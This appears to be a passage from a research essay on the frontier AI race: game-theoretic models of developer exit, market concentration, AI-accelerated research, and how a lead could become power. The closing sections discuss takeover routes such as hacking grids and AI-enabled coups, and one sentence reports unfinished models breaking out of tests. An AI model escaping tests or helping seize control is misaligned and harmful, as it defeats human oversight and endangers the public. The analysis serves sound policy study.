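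The chance of disaster depends on who hires A's staff. If they joined B and raised its capability to 0.8, B's lead over C would be 0.25 and the chance of disaster 50%. If they joined C instead, C might overtake B, and the danger would depend on the new gap between them. In this model, safety suffers least when all of a failed leader's researchers join the next company in line, which also leaves one company furthest ahead.

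*Rigging the Lobbying Process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) showed a similar effect in lobbying. A politician who wants lobbyists to spend as much as possible can gain by excluding the lobbyist who values the prize most. The paper models lobbying as an all-pay auction, in which everybody pays their bid and the highest bidder wins. A race between AI developers is similar in that the losers can't recover what they spent on training.

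Suppose three contestants value the prize at 10, 4 and 3.9. The second will never spend more than 4, so the strongest never needs to either. But if the strongest always spent the same amount below 4, the second could win by spending slightly more, so both have to be unpredictable. The strongest spends anything from 0 to 4 with equal probability, or 2 on average. The second is discouraged enough to spend nothing 60% of the time and averages 2 otherwise, or 0.8 overall. The third doesn't compete, so total spending averages 2.8.

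Without the strongest competitor, the remaining two are almost evenly matched. One's effort averages 1.95 and the other's about 1.9, so total effort rises to about 3.85. If effort means speed at the expense of safety, removing the leader makes the race more dangerous.

This depends on two conditions. First, the remaining contestants must value the prize similarly. If the third contestant valued it at 2 instead of 3.9, removing the strongest would reduce total effort to 1.5. With the other two values unchanged, removing the strongest raises total effort only if the third values the prize at more than about 3.1.

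Second, the contestant who makes the most effort must be certain to win. In many contests, extra effort only improves the odds. If each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, removing any of the three lowers total effort, and removing the strongest lowers it most.

| Who leaves | Total effort if the highest effort wins | Total effort if effort buys lottery tickets |
|---|---|---|
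| Nobody | 2.80 | 3.30 |
| The strongest (10) | 3.85 | 1.97 |
| The second (4) | 2.71 | 2.81 |
| The third (3.9) | 2.80 | 2.86 |

So the effect of losing the leader depends on how decisive it is to be first. Gan's main scenario is closer to the lottery, because a developer a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize only 55% of the time. Someone who expects the first AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage should find the all-pay auction more realistic and worry more about what happens after a leader leaves the race.

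The field in late 2026 doesn't look much like the example with 10, 4 and 3.9. On Artificial Analysis's October index, Anthropic was barely ahead of OpenAI, and Google was well behind both. If the index is roughly right, Anthropic's departure would leave OpenAI with a bigger lead than Anthropic has now, which should reduce the pressure to race. Google's departure would change little between the two leaders. The exclusion result would become relevant if one company pulled well ahead of several equal pursuers and then failed.

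Some developers are also more careful than others, and the models differ on whose departure matters. In Polborn's model, all players settle on the same level of risk, and only the most reckless one determines which levels are possible. Losing a careful player would therefore make no difference, while losing the most reckless one could make everybody safer. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when a firm convincingly commits to caution, its rivals slow down too, so losing that firm would make the rest go faster.

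*Racing to Ruin* suggests how both could be right. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms suspects that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop, and learns only after a delay whether the rival has stopped. If the firms have little trust in each other, they race until disaster strikes, even if both would have preferred to stop together. With more trust, stopping at once becomes possible, and with a great deal of trust, two rational firms become very unlikely to race forever. The reasoning probably carries over to a larger field. An agreement could become possible among the remaining developers if the one that left was never expected to stop, but it could fall through if they lost one that everybody trusted.

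Anthropic's case for staying in the race therefore depends partly on its reputation. The company would need to be careful, and its rivals would need to believe that it would stop if they did.

### A rival that slows down or falls behind

Gan's model also covers a developer that stays in the race but deliberately slows down. If one of three developers slows to the pace of a common rule, spending 0.06% of its compute on research, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of compute. The chance of catastrophe therefore falls only to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the industry would get if all three slowed down. Milder restraint is about as inefficient. If one developer cuts its research to 10%, its rivals cut theirs to 46% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 68%.

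The slow developer has only about a 1% chance of winning the prize and adds almost nothing to the danger, so it has nearly left the race. Yet its rivals still spend far more on research than the 11% they would choose in Gan's main scenario if it had left completely. This is because Gan assumes that when a developer leaves, each survivor becomes responsible for half the industry's danger instead of a third and takes more care, whereas if a developer only slows down, the others still count a third. For anyone who doubts that a rival's departure would make a company feel more responsible, 57% is the better estimate of what removal would achieve.

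When one developer holds back a little, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Their chances of winning improve, which makes their positions more valuable. Any further improvement then adds proportionally less to that value, which is a reason to slow down. But the rivals are also competing more closely with each other, which is a reason to speed up. Their response depends on how large the prize is compared with the value each developer keeps whether or not it wins. Rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N−2) times that value, where N is the number of developers. This multiple is 0 for two developers, 3 for three and 8 for four.

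Gan sets the prize at three times the value each developer keeps. At that level, if one developer showed a little more restraint, its rival would slow down in a race of two. The others would not react in a race of three, and would speed up a little in a race of four. A smaller field could therefore also be safer because a single rival is more likely than several to copy a developer that holds back. This effect of field size helps reconcile Gan with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who are more hopeful that caution spreads.

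A developer that runs out of money hasn't chosen to be careful, though, and may respond by taking more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some evidence for this, because its players tended to choose unsafe development when they fell behind. The researchers recruited 338 people online and paired them as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved it forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

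The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency. A setback could then wipe out the winner's earnings, and the risk of this rose with how often the winner had chosen unsafe development. If the winner had never chosen safe development, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter. The rival's last move had a stronger effect. When the players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the rival had just played unsafe.

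This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers had planned to test whether people behaved more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and whether their taste for risk predicted their choices. They found neither effect, and analysed players' positions in the race only afterwards. The effect of a lead is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and is not significant when each player's first move is excluded. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AGI disaster would hurt everyone. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show what happens when a competitor leaves.

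If real companies behave the same way, weakening a developer could be worse for safety than removing it. Armstrong's model doesn't capture this risk because, in it, a laggard's carelessness harms nobody. That assumption seems too optimistic after a year in which unfinished models broke out of tests at more than one company. A struggling developer in third place could still cause an accident if it cut its security staff to afford another training run.

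### The winner's conduct

None of these models includes the harm a winner could do with AGI that works, so a company that wins safely and then uses its AI to dominate everyone else would not count as a disaster in any of them. Gan measures danger only during the takeoff period and assumes that it ends when a developer completes its AGI. Armstrong and colleagues count a safe AI as a success whoever owns it, and consider how much teams would dislike losing only because it makes them race harder. Tan compares the race with what a planner acting for society would choose, but the comparison concerns how early the players deploy AGI and how likely that is to end in ruin.

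This biases the comparison in favour of removing competitors, and the bias is largest when the last competitor is removed. The industry Gan finds safest has a single developer, and nobody would be able to match or restrain that developer.

For a rough calculation, suppose an unchecked winner would do half as much harm as a catastrophe, and that there is no chance of an unchecked winner with three developers. In Gan's main scenario, removing one developer lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. Expected harm would then fall unless the chance of an unchecked winner, if catastrophe were avoided, rose to about 94%. But if the removal lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 8%, a chance of just over 4% would cancel the benefit.

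People who think a race to AGI will probably end in catastrophe can accept a good deal of concentrated power in exchange for a slower race. For those who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or less, even a small increase in the chance of an unchecked winner could outweigh the gain in safety.

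## Market concentration after a competitor leaves

When a developer stops selling its models, its customers have to find another supplier, and their choices determine how concentrated the market becomes. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms. With shares in per cent, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Because shares are squared, one firm with 40% adds twice as much to the index as two firms with 20% each. Competition authorities use the HHI as a first check on proposed mergers.

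### How an exit changes the index

Suppose four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the 20 per cent firm closes and its customers spread among the others in proportion to their size, each remaining firm's share grows by a quarter, to 50, 37.5 and 12.5 per cent, and the HHI rises to about 4,063. If the leader buys the firm instead and keeps all its customers, the shares become 60, 30 and 10 per cent and the HHI is 4,600.

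Measured by the HHI, a market can end up less concentrated if a small competitor buys a failing firm than if that firm closes. If the smallest firm bought the 20% firm, the shares would be 40%, 30% and 30%, and the HHI would rise only to 3,400.

A formula gives the result of a closure for any market. Let H be the HHI with shares written as fractions (0.3 instead of 3,000) and let s be the share of the firm that closes. Its departure removes s² from the sum. Each survivor's share then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s), so the squared shares grow by the square of that factor:

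H′ = (H − s²) / (1 − s)²

Concentration rises if H′ is greater than H, which simplifies to H > s/(2 − s). If the closed firm had 20% of the market, the threshold is 0.2/1.8, or an HHI of about 1,111. The market in the example started at 3,000, so the closure made it more concentrated.

The closure of a dominant firm can lower the HHI. Suppose a leader has 70% of the market and three rivals have 10% each. The HHI is 5,200, just below 5,385, the threshold under which closing a firm that size lowers the index. If the leader closes and its customers split evenly among the rivals, each rival has a third of the market and the HHI falls to 3,333. But 70% of customers have lost the product they chose, and everyone has three suppliers to choose from instead of four. A lower HHI after a closure is therefore poor evidence that customers are better off.

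### Market shares in 2026

The most detailed recent figures for business customers come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. In *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), Menlo estimated that in September Anthropic received 55% of what companies spent on connecting their own software to language models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Menlo surveyed nearly 400 American executives and combined their answers with public accounts and other firms' data, according to *Компании увеличили расходы на внедрение ИИ в 5,4 раза* (2026). Those executives oversaw more than $4 billion of AI spending, only about 2% of the $177 billion that Menlo estimates for companies worldwide.

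The venture capital firm a16z, which has a stake in OpenAI, got a very different result when it surveyed 100 chief information officers at very large companies around the end of 2025. Its report, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, puts OpenAI's share of these companies' spending on models at about 56%. Menlo's 2025 figures were 27% for OpenAI and 40% for Anthropic, so each investor found that the company it had invested in was ahead. Both may have been honest, because large established companies probably spend less on AI coding tools, Anthropic's strongest business, than technology start-ups do.

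Surveys that count companies instead of dollars rank the suppliers differently again. In August, 162 companies named their main platform for building AI agents, and 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Menlo's ranking by spending is still plausible, because Anthropic's total revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's in the third quarter and OpenAI earns a larger share of its revenue from consumers.

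OpenAI is well ahead among consumers, but the size of its lead depends on whether one counts phone apps. The marketing agency Graphite compared six chatbots' combined web and app traffic from July to September, using estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb. ChatGPT had 81.4%, Claude 6.8%, Gemini 5% and DeepSeek 4% (*ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов*, 2026). On websites alone, ChatGPT had 56.4% in September, Gemini 25% and Claude 9.6%, according to Similarweb (Infobae, *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados*, 2026).

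Graphite's figure for Gemini looks too low. It implies about 5 sessions a month for each of Gemini's 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025, compared with about 50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Graphite may be missing much of Gemini's use on phones. Neither estimate counts the AI answers in Google's search results, so both understate Google's position.

The table applies the formula to these three sets of shares. It treats the 5% of business spending outside the top three as a single supplier.

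| Market | Who leaves | HHI before | HHI after | Largest remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending (Menlo) | Anthropic | 4,090 | 5,270 | OpenAI, 69% |
| Business spending (Menlo) | OpenAI | 4,090 | 6,580 | Anthropic, 80% |
| Business spending (Menlo) | Google | 4,090 | 4,840 | Anthropic, 60% |
| Chatbots, web and apps (Graphite) | OpenAI | 6,720 | 2,650 | Anthropic, 37% |
| Chatbots, web only (Similarweb) | OpenAI | 3,920 | 3,880 | Google, 57% |

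OpenAI's exit could make the business market much more concentrated. It would raise concentration there more than Anthropic's exit would, even though OpenAI is smaller, because Anthropic would be left with four fifths of spending. Among chatbots, Graphite's figures imply that OpenAI's exit would greatly reduce concentration. The web figures imply almost no change, because Google would replace OpenAI as the dominant firm.

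A market can also become more concentrated without losing a competitor. On Menlo's figures for 2025, when Google still had 21% of business spending, the HHI was between about 2,800 and 2,900. It has since risen by about 1,200 points because Anthropic's share grew and Google's shrank. Anthropic's exit would now add about as much again.

### Where the customers would go

The table's HHI of 6,580 assumes that OpenAI's customers would move to the remaining suppliers in proportion to their market shares, which they probably would not do. If all of OpenAI's business spending went to Anthropic, the HHI would be about 7,500, but if it all went to Google, the HHI would be only about 4,650. It could even fall to about 3,100 if the spending were spread among many small suppliers, such as companies that run open-weight models for others.

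SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* reports a March 2026 survey of about 500 organisations, in which 56% were using OpenAI's models and planned to continue, 48% said the same of Claude and 40% of Gemini. These figures total 144%, so many organisations must use more than one developer's models. If OpenAI closed, those using its models alongside another developer's could move work to a supplier their lawyers and security staff had already approved. A developer that few of OpenAI's customers already use would gain less than its market share suggests.

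Customers also want different things. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) breaks down AI spending by American businesses that use Ramp, a corporate payments company. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. These teams often want the strongest coding model, so engineers who lost access to OpenAI's would probably favour Anthropic's. Customer service teams accounted for another 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June, and they can often manage with a cheaper model.

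*全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports Menlo's finding that open-weight models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure use), compared with about $0.70 for closed models. Open-weight models handle 19% of the tokens that American companies use but receive only 4% of the spending, and the price difference explains almost all of that gap. If many customers moved to open-weight models, the index based on spending would reflect little of that shift.

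A few large customers would have a disproportionate effect on market shares after a competitor left. According to Inc. Russia, Ramp tracks payments by more than 85,000 American companies, and about 1% of them supply 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the group. Fewer than a thousand companies could largely determine the new shares in Ramp's sample. Most of them are technology and finance companies with venture funding, so they may well make similar choices.

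Some customers would take longer to move because they have built software around OpenAI's tools and would have to rebuild part of it first. Of the companies in Marshall's survey that used OpenAI's tools for building agents, 69% had made them their main platform, compared with 38% for Anthropic's. The new supplier would also need enough chips to serve the extra customers, so Google, which probably has the most to spare, could gain more than its share.

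Google also has an advantage with consumers because it can put Gemini in front of people who already use its other products. Infobae considers this a decisive factor in Gemini's rise from 13.6% of chatbot web visits in October 2025 to 25% in September 2026. If ChatGPT closed and its users moved to other chatbots in proportion to the shares Graphite reports, more would go to Claude than to Gemini, which seems unlikely.

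The index would also lag if a developer stopped training frontier models but kept selling its existing ones. The developer's market share might not fall much for months after it left the race.

### Why concentration might last

If newcomers soon replaced a developer that left, the rise in concentration wouldn't matter much. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* why newcomers might fail to. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a model, however many people use it, but little for each answer. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving a customer costs $5. A developer with 100 million customers pays $15 per customer, while one with 10 million pays $105. When a competitor leaves, the survivors can spread their training costs over its former customers too, but a newcomer still has to pay the full training cost before it has any customers.

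AI developers benefit from economies of scope as well as scale, because one model can correct an essay, plan a holiday and check computer code. A developer that trains a good general model can therefore enter many markets without paying the full training cost again.

The fixed cost has also been growing quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute to train frontier models roughly tripled each year. If sales don't grow as fast, the market can support fewer developers. Suppose each developer has to spend $30 billion a year on new models, and the industry has $100 billion left after the cost of serving customers. That is enough for three developers to cover their costs. If the required spending triples and the available money only doubles, there is enough for only two. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will grow faster.

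Data from users may be less of a concern. A popular chatbot gives its developer conversations that can improve the next model, which may attract more users. But this data is not the main source of improvement, and if each extra conversation improves a model less than the one before, the feedback can favour a developer that is behind. People also don't benefit directly when others join ChatGPT, the way they do when their friends join a social network. Habit may protect a leader more, since many people won't try another chatbot if the one they use is good enough.

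Developers also depend on the companies that sell them cloud computing and chips. When Korinek and Vipra were writing, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and had begun to build competing models. They warned that Microsoft could use its control over OpenAI's computing to cripple the company. A large technology company that owns a developer can also build its models into office software or a search engine that people already use. This can make products cheaper and better, but it also makes the market harder to enter for a company that has only a model.

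Korinek and Vipra fear that these forces could cause market tipping, in which a firm's advantage reinforces itself until one or a few firms have almost the whole market. They compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, each hoping to be the one that survived. Eventually most could no longer afford the losses, and the survivors earned monopoly profits. The price war of summer 2026 would fit the early part of that pattern, and the departure of a large developer could be the start of the shake-out.

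### Evidence that leads don't last

When Korinek and Vipra wrote the first draft of their paper in September 2023, OpenAI appeared to have a monopoly because GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. A year later, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

The number of competitors has kept growing since. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts the developers whose models offer the best performance available at their price, a group it calls the AI economic frontier. That group grew from 2 to 8 in three years. The wider field of developers making language models for cognitive tasks grew from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%. A model usually stays on the frontier for only a few months.

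The OECD's count of eight developers on the economic frontier is more useful for assessing buyers' options than for assessing the race to AGI. A cheap model can be on that frontier even if it is much less capable than the best, as long as no developer offers a better one at the same price. The eight may include only three or four that could plausibly build AGI first.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, looked only at capability and found that the lead had changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The top positions were still contested in late 2026, with Anthropic narrowly ahead on Artificial Analysis's index and Google ahead on Arena.

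Frequent changes in which company leads show that none of the leaders can yet shut out the others, but they don't show that newcomers can join them. Much of the turnover is OpenAI, Anthropic and Google overtaking one another. xAI did reach the top three on the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used within 17 months of its founding, though it had Musk's funding. If one of the three regular leaders left, fewer companies would be able to overtake the next leader, and each lead might last longer.

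Business customers have also switched developers, though more slowly than the rankings have changed. OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023 and a quarter by mid-2025, when Anthropic had 32%, according to Menlo Ventures (2025). Those figures measure use, so they aren't directly comparable with the spending shares for 2026, but they do show that a company with half the market could lose its lead within two years. Anthropic now has a slightly larger share than OpenAI had at the end of 2023, and a Menlo partner has said that no company's lead is permanent.

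### The argument from fast followers

Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the industry does not tend towards monopoly. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could, such as a railway line between two towns. They accept that AI has high fixed costs and low running costs, but argue that a developer can match today's best model for much less money by waiting about six months.

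A model's performance rises slowly with the compute used to train it. If doubling performance takes a thousand times as much compute, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can still reach about 79% of the leader's performance. Training methods also improve. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months. They point out that if railway track had become cheaper that fast, a competitor could have built a second line a few years after the first for a small fraction of the price.

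Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed GPT-4 less than two years after GPT-4's release. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, while DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on V3. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made the cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's methods.

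At the estimated rate of progress, costs halve every eight months, so they fall by only about 40% in six months. If the leader's spending triples each year, a follower that stays six months behind has to spend about a third as much as the leader. That is still far more than most companies can afford, and the follower's spending also has to triple each year.

More recent figures weaken Goldstein and Salib's argument that fixed costs are too small to exclude competitors. Their example compares a training cost of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5 with more than $10 billion of revenue. According to Menlo, by September 2026 the industry was spending $102.5 billion a year on developing models, while companies were spending $176.8 billion a year on using AI. The development figure covers more than single training runs, and the usage figure leaves out consumers, but fixed costs now look much larger relative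 to sales than in that example.

They are more convincing about users' data. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This requires good problems and virtual environments more than conversations with customers. The products also differ, so someone may prefer Claude for code and ChatGPT for mathematics and pay for both, which makes it harder for one firm to serve everyone.

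Open-weight models are the main fast followers. Epoch put them about four months behind the best closed models, while Goldstein and Salib put them six months behind. In October, the best model listed as open-weight still scored 12 points below Anthropic's best on Artificial Analysis's index.

Chinese companies supply most of these models and account for 89% of what American companies spend on them. Moonshot's Kimi alone accounts for 61%. An American ban on Chinese models would therefore at once remove much of what protects customers from monopoly prices.

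Fast followers are much less able to replace a missing competitor at the frontier. Their 4% of spending won't pay for many frontier training runs. A developer that stays four months behind can keep prices down, but it doesn't threaten to reach AGI first unless the leader stops. Customers could be well protected from a monopolist even if only one or two companies were competing to reach AGI first.

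### What could end the turnover

Developers may run out of money to keep up. The OECD cites figures showing that the five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and expected to spend $660 billion in 2026. It warns that higher energy costs and tighter financing could favour companies that own their infrastructure. Google is the only one of the three leading developers that does.

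Sales may not grow fast enough to pay for all this. Menlo found that companies' spending on AI had risen more than fivefold in a year, but growth appears to have slowed sharply since. Among Ramp's customers, AI spending rose only 1.65% in October, or about 22% a year at that rate. Prices per token fell by 21% that month. Ramp's customers aren't typical of American business, and one month is a short period. But if the cost of a frontier model continued to triple each year while sales grew by a fifth, most developers would have to stop. The first departure would give the survivors more customers and might postpone the next one. It would also show investors the risk of funding a newcomer.

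Developers could also stop releasing their best models widely, as Anthropic temporarily did with Mythos. The OECD is concerned that selective access to the most capable models could favour large firms in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Morgan Stanley and Duolingo, early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. Limiting access would also hurt developers behind the leader, because they learn partly by studying the leader's models and training on those models' answers.

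Holding back a model can also shrink the leader's lead, as Amodei believes it did with Mythos. The lead would shrink less if the developer could use the model to improve its own research in the meantime. Public rankings wouldn't reflect a lead based on an unreleased model, since outsiders can't test it. Epoch's figure of seven weeks could therefore underestimate how long a developer stays ahead.

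The strongest reason to expect turnover to end is that AI may speed up its owner's research, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. If the next generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each generation then makes research 50% faster, later generations take 8, 5.3, 3.6 and 2.4 months. A competitor that starts three months behind and improves at the same rate stays three months behind. That delay is a quarter of the first generation's development time, but it is longer than the fifth's. The leader therefore finishes the fifth generation before its competitor finishes the fourth, so the competitor is always working with worse tools.

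This happens only if research doesn't become harder at the same rate. If each generation also required 50% more work than the last, every generation would take 12 months, and a good idea or a larger data centre could still put the follower ahead. Korinek and Vipra state the same condition for their argument, and nobody yet knows whether it holds.

One proposal for keeping the market open is for developers to share research results and give outsiders quick access to the leading companies' most capable AI tools. Its proponents admit that this could conflict with safety, because a model that helps a competitor catch up might also help someone build a weapon. If AI became dangerous enough, they think governments would have to accept less competition to protect people from greater harm.

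## How a lead becomes power over others, and how rivals limit it

A company that sold most of the world's AI could overcharge its customers, but it couldn't necessarily make them obey. To do that, it would need a capability that its opponents lacked and enough time to use it before they caught up or a government intervened. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to overcome all opposition.

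In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that how much a given lead matters depends on how fast AI advances. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks, a developer with a three-month lead could finish before anyone else began. If the same progress took decades, that lead would hardly matter.

### Keeping a capability exclusive

A developer's lead gives it little power over others once it sells them its best model, so it has to hold something back to keep an advantage. Developers already hold models back for months at a time to test them and use them internally. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November.

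A close competitor gives an AI developer a reason to sell its best models. If Anthropic kept its best model to itself for a year, OpenAI could sell a similar one and take its customers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to merge Western developers, points out that a developer without competitors would lose this reason to sell its most advanced systems. If it kept them to itself, everyone else would have weaker tools for their work and for protecting themselves.

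A developer can also lose exclusive access to a capability through theft, a published discovery or a researcher who changes jobs. But these checks are unreliable, and the developer can guard against all of them. It is harder to stop a rival from reaching the same capability through its own research.

### Whether AI speeds up AI research

A few months' lead would matter much more if the leader could use its best model to build the next one faster. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic added that the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

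The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, 11 weeks of access to confidential research, staff and data on unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a wider range of about 1.3 to 3 for the overall conclusion.

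According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the models' faster improvement. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI, with a good deal of uncertainty. If that estimate is right, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its former level. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people.

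Anthropic was slightly more cautious. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" of at least twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more compute. In the week METR published its report, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, which implies it had not yet found a sustained doubling.

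In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. An estimate of 1.9 with that much uncertainty is compatible with either view, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Whether the acceleration will continue matters more. Cotra calculates that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

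There are reasons to doubt that extrapolation. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models improved less than twice as fast. The employees may have overestimated their gains. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help.

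Both figures could also be right. Suppose staff can do half the work of building a model 12 times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as ever. The whole process then goes only about 1.8 times as fast. To make it go ten times as fast, Anthropic would have to cut the slow half to less than a tenth of the time the whole process originally took, however quickly AI did the rest. METR found no bottleneck, which is some evidence against this explanation, but METR looked only about a year ahead.

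Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had removed evidence for them. The study also covers only one company, and if OpenAI's research is speeding up at the same rate, Anthropic's acceleration gives it a smaller advantage than the headline suggests.

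### The distance to third place

Removing the runner-up extends the leader's lead to its distance from the third developer. Suppose A is two months ahead of B and six months ahead of C, and A builds an AI that makes its research ten times faster. By the time B reaches the same point two months later, A has made as much progress as it would have made in 20 months at its earlier pace. If B has left the race, C is the next to reach that point, six months after A, and by then A has made 60 months' worth of progress.

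| Speed of A's research | Progress before B catches up to A's starting point | Progress before C does |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 2 months | 6 months |
| 1.9 times as fast | 3.8 months | 11.4 months |
| Ten times as fast | 20 months | 60 months |

In December 2026, a government whose AI models were twenty months behind would have models from April 2025, when companies were already selling AI that could write and run code. It might have some hope of understanding what a current model was doing. If it were sixty months behind, its models would date from December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it would have very little hope of doing so.

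The example assumes that a developer's research speeds up all at once, and only when it reaches A's starting point. It also assumes that C learns nothing from A in the meantime. If C could buy tools from A that made C's research five times faster, C would reach that point in 1.2 months, and A would be only 12 months of progress ahead. So the danger comes from a long lead combined with exclusive use of the tool.

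A's advantage also depends on where B's researchers go. If they joined C and helped it narrow the gap to four months, A's advantage would peak at 40 months instead of 60. If they joined A, the peak would probably be higher than 60. If C left instead of B, A's lead over B would not change, and if A left, B would be four months ahead of C.

The ten-fold speed-up is an assumption, and it is more than five times METR's estimate for Anthropic. The gaps are also illustrative, since nobody can measure leads in months with much confidence. If OpenAI left, Google would probably be Anthropic's closest American competitor. That would increase Anthropic's lead considerably on Artificial Analysis's index, but Google is already ahead in users' votes on Arena.

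### Turning the lead into money or force

An AI developer can turn a technical lead into power through the economy. Korinek and Vipra consider a case in which AI, given the necessary hardware, could do any work that people do. The market for AI would then be the entire economy, and whoever controlled it would gain political and social power as well as profits. For example, a ministry that had replaced most of its staff with one company's AI could hardly enforce a law against that company if doing so might mean losing the service.

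Developers are far from that position. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, roughly 1% of US federal spending. The economic route also depends on AI becoming as useful as its developers hope. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that generative AI will add only 0.07% a year to growth over a decade. In that case, they write, the concentration of its market would matter little in economic history.

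If AI does become that important, governments could regulate it like electricity. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring a dominant developer to serve everyone and to charge similar customers the same price, which might protect customers from a monopolist without restoring competition. But Forethought notes that a developer bound only by policy may find a way to change the policy, while one with competitors has to serve customers to survive.

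The military route could be quicker. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes fears that a country with a large enough lead could find its enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that let nothing through. The enemy's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter it. The paper also gives objections. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. Others expect spies to steal any advantage before it matters, and sceptics point out that even a brilliant weapon has to go through procurement and production.

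That last objection is particularly strong for a company, which has no army and would need factories to build one. Building a missile defence would take much longer than a six-month lead, even if AI designed it in a day. Hacking is the main exception, because it needs computers that a developer already has, and a company that could break into weapons, power grids and banks might not need to build anything.

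A lead could also be dangerous without being decisive. AI capabilities are hard to count, so two countries could disagree about which was stronger. A country that feared losing its deterrent might attack while it still could, even if that fear was mistaken.

### Seizing a government from within

A small group could gain control of an army by taking over the government that commands it, without having to defeat the army. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the possibility that leaders of AI companies, heads of state or military officers could seize power this way.

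Their argument starts from the fact that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some soldiers obeyed orders slowly, and legislators got into the parliament building and voted within hours to lift martial law. An AI that replaced those soldiers might follow its orders at once.

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could remove this protection:

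- A leader could openly build AI systems that obey only him. If a president replaced soldiers and officials with such systems, he would no longer depend on people who might refuse an illegal order.
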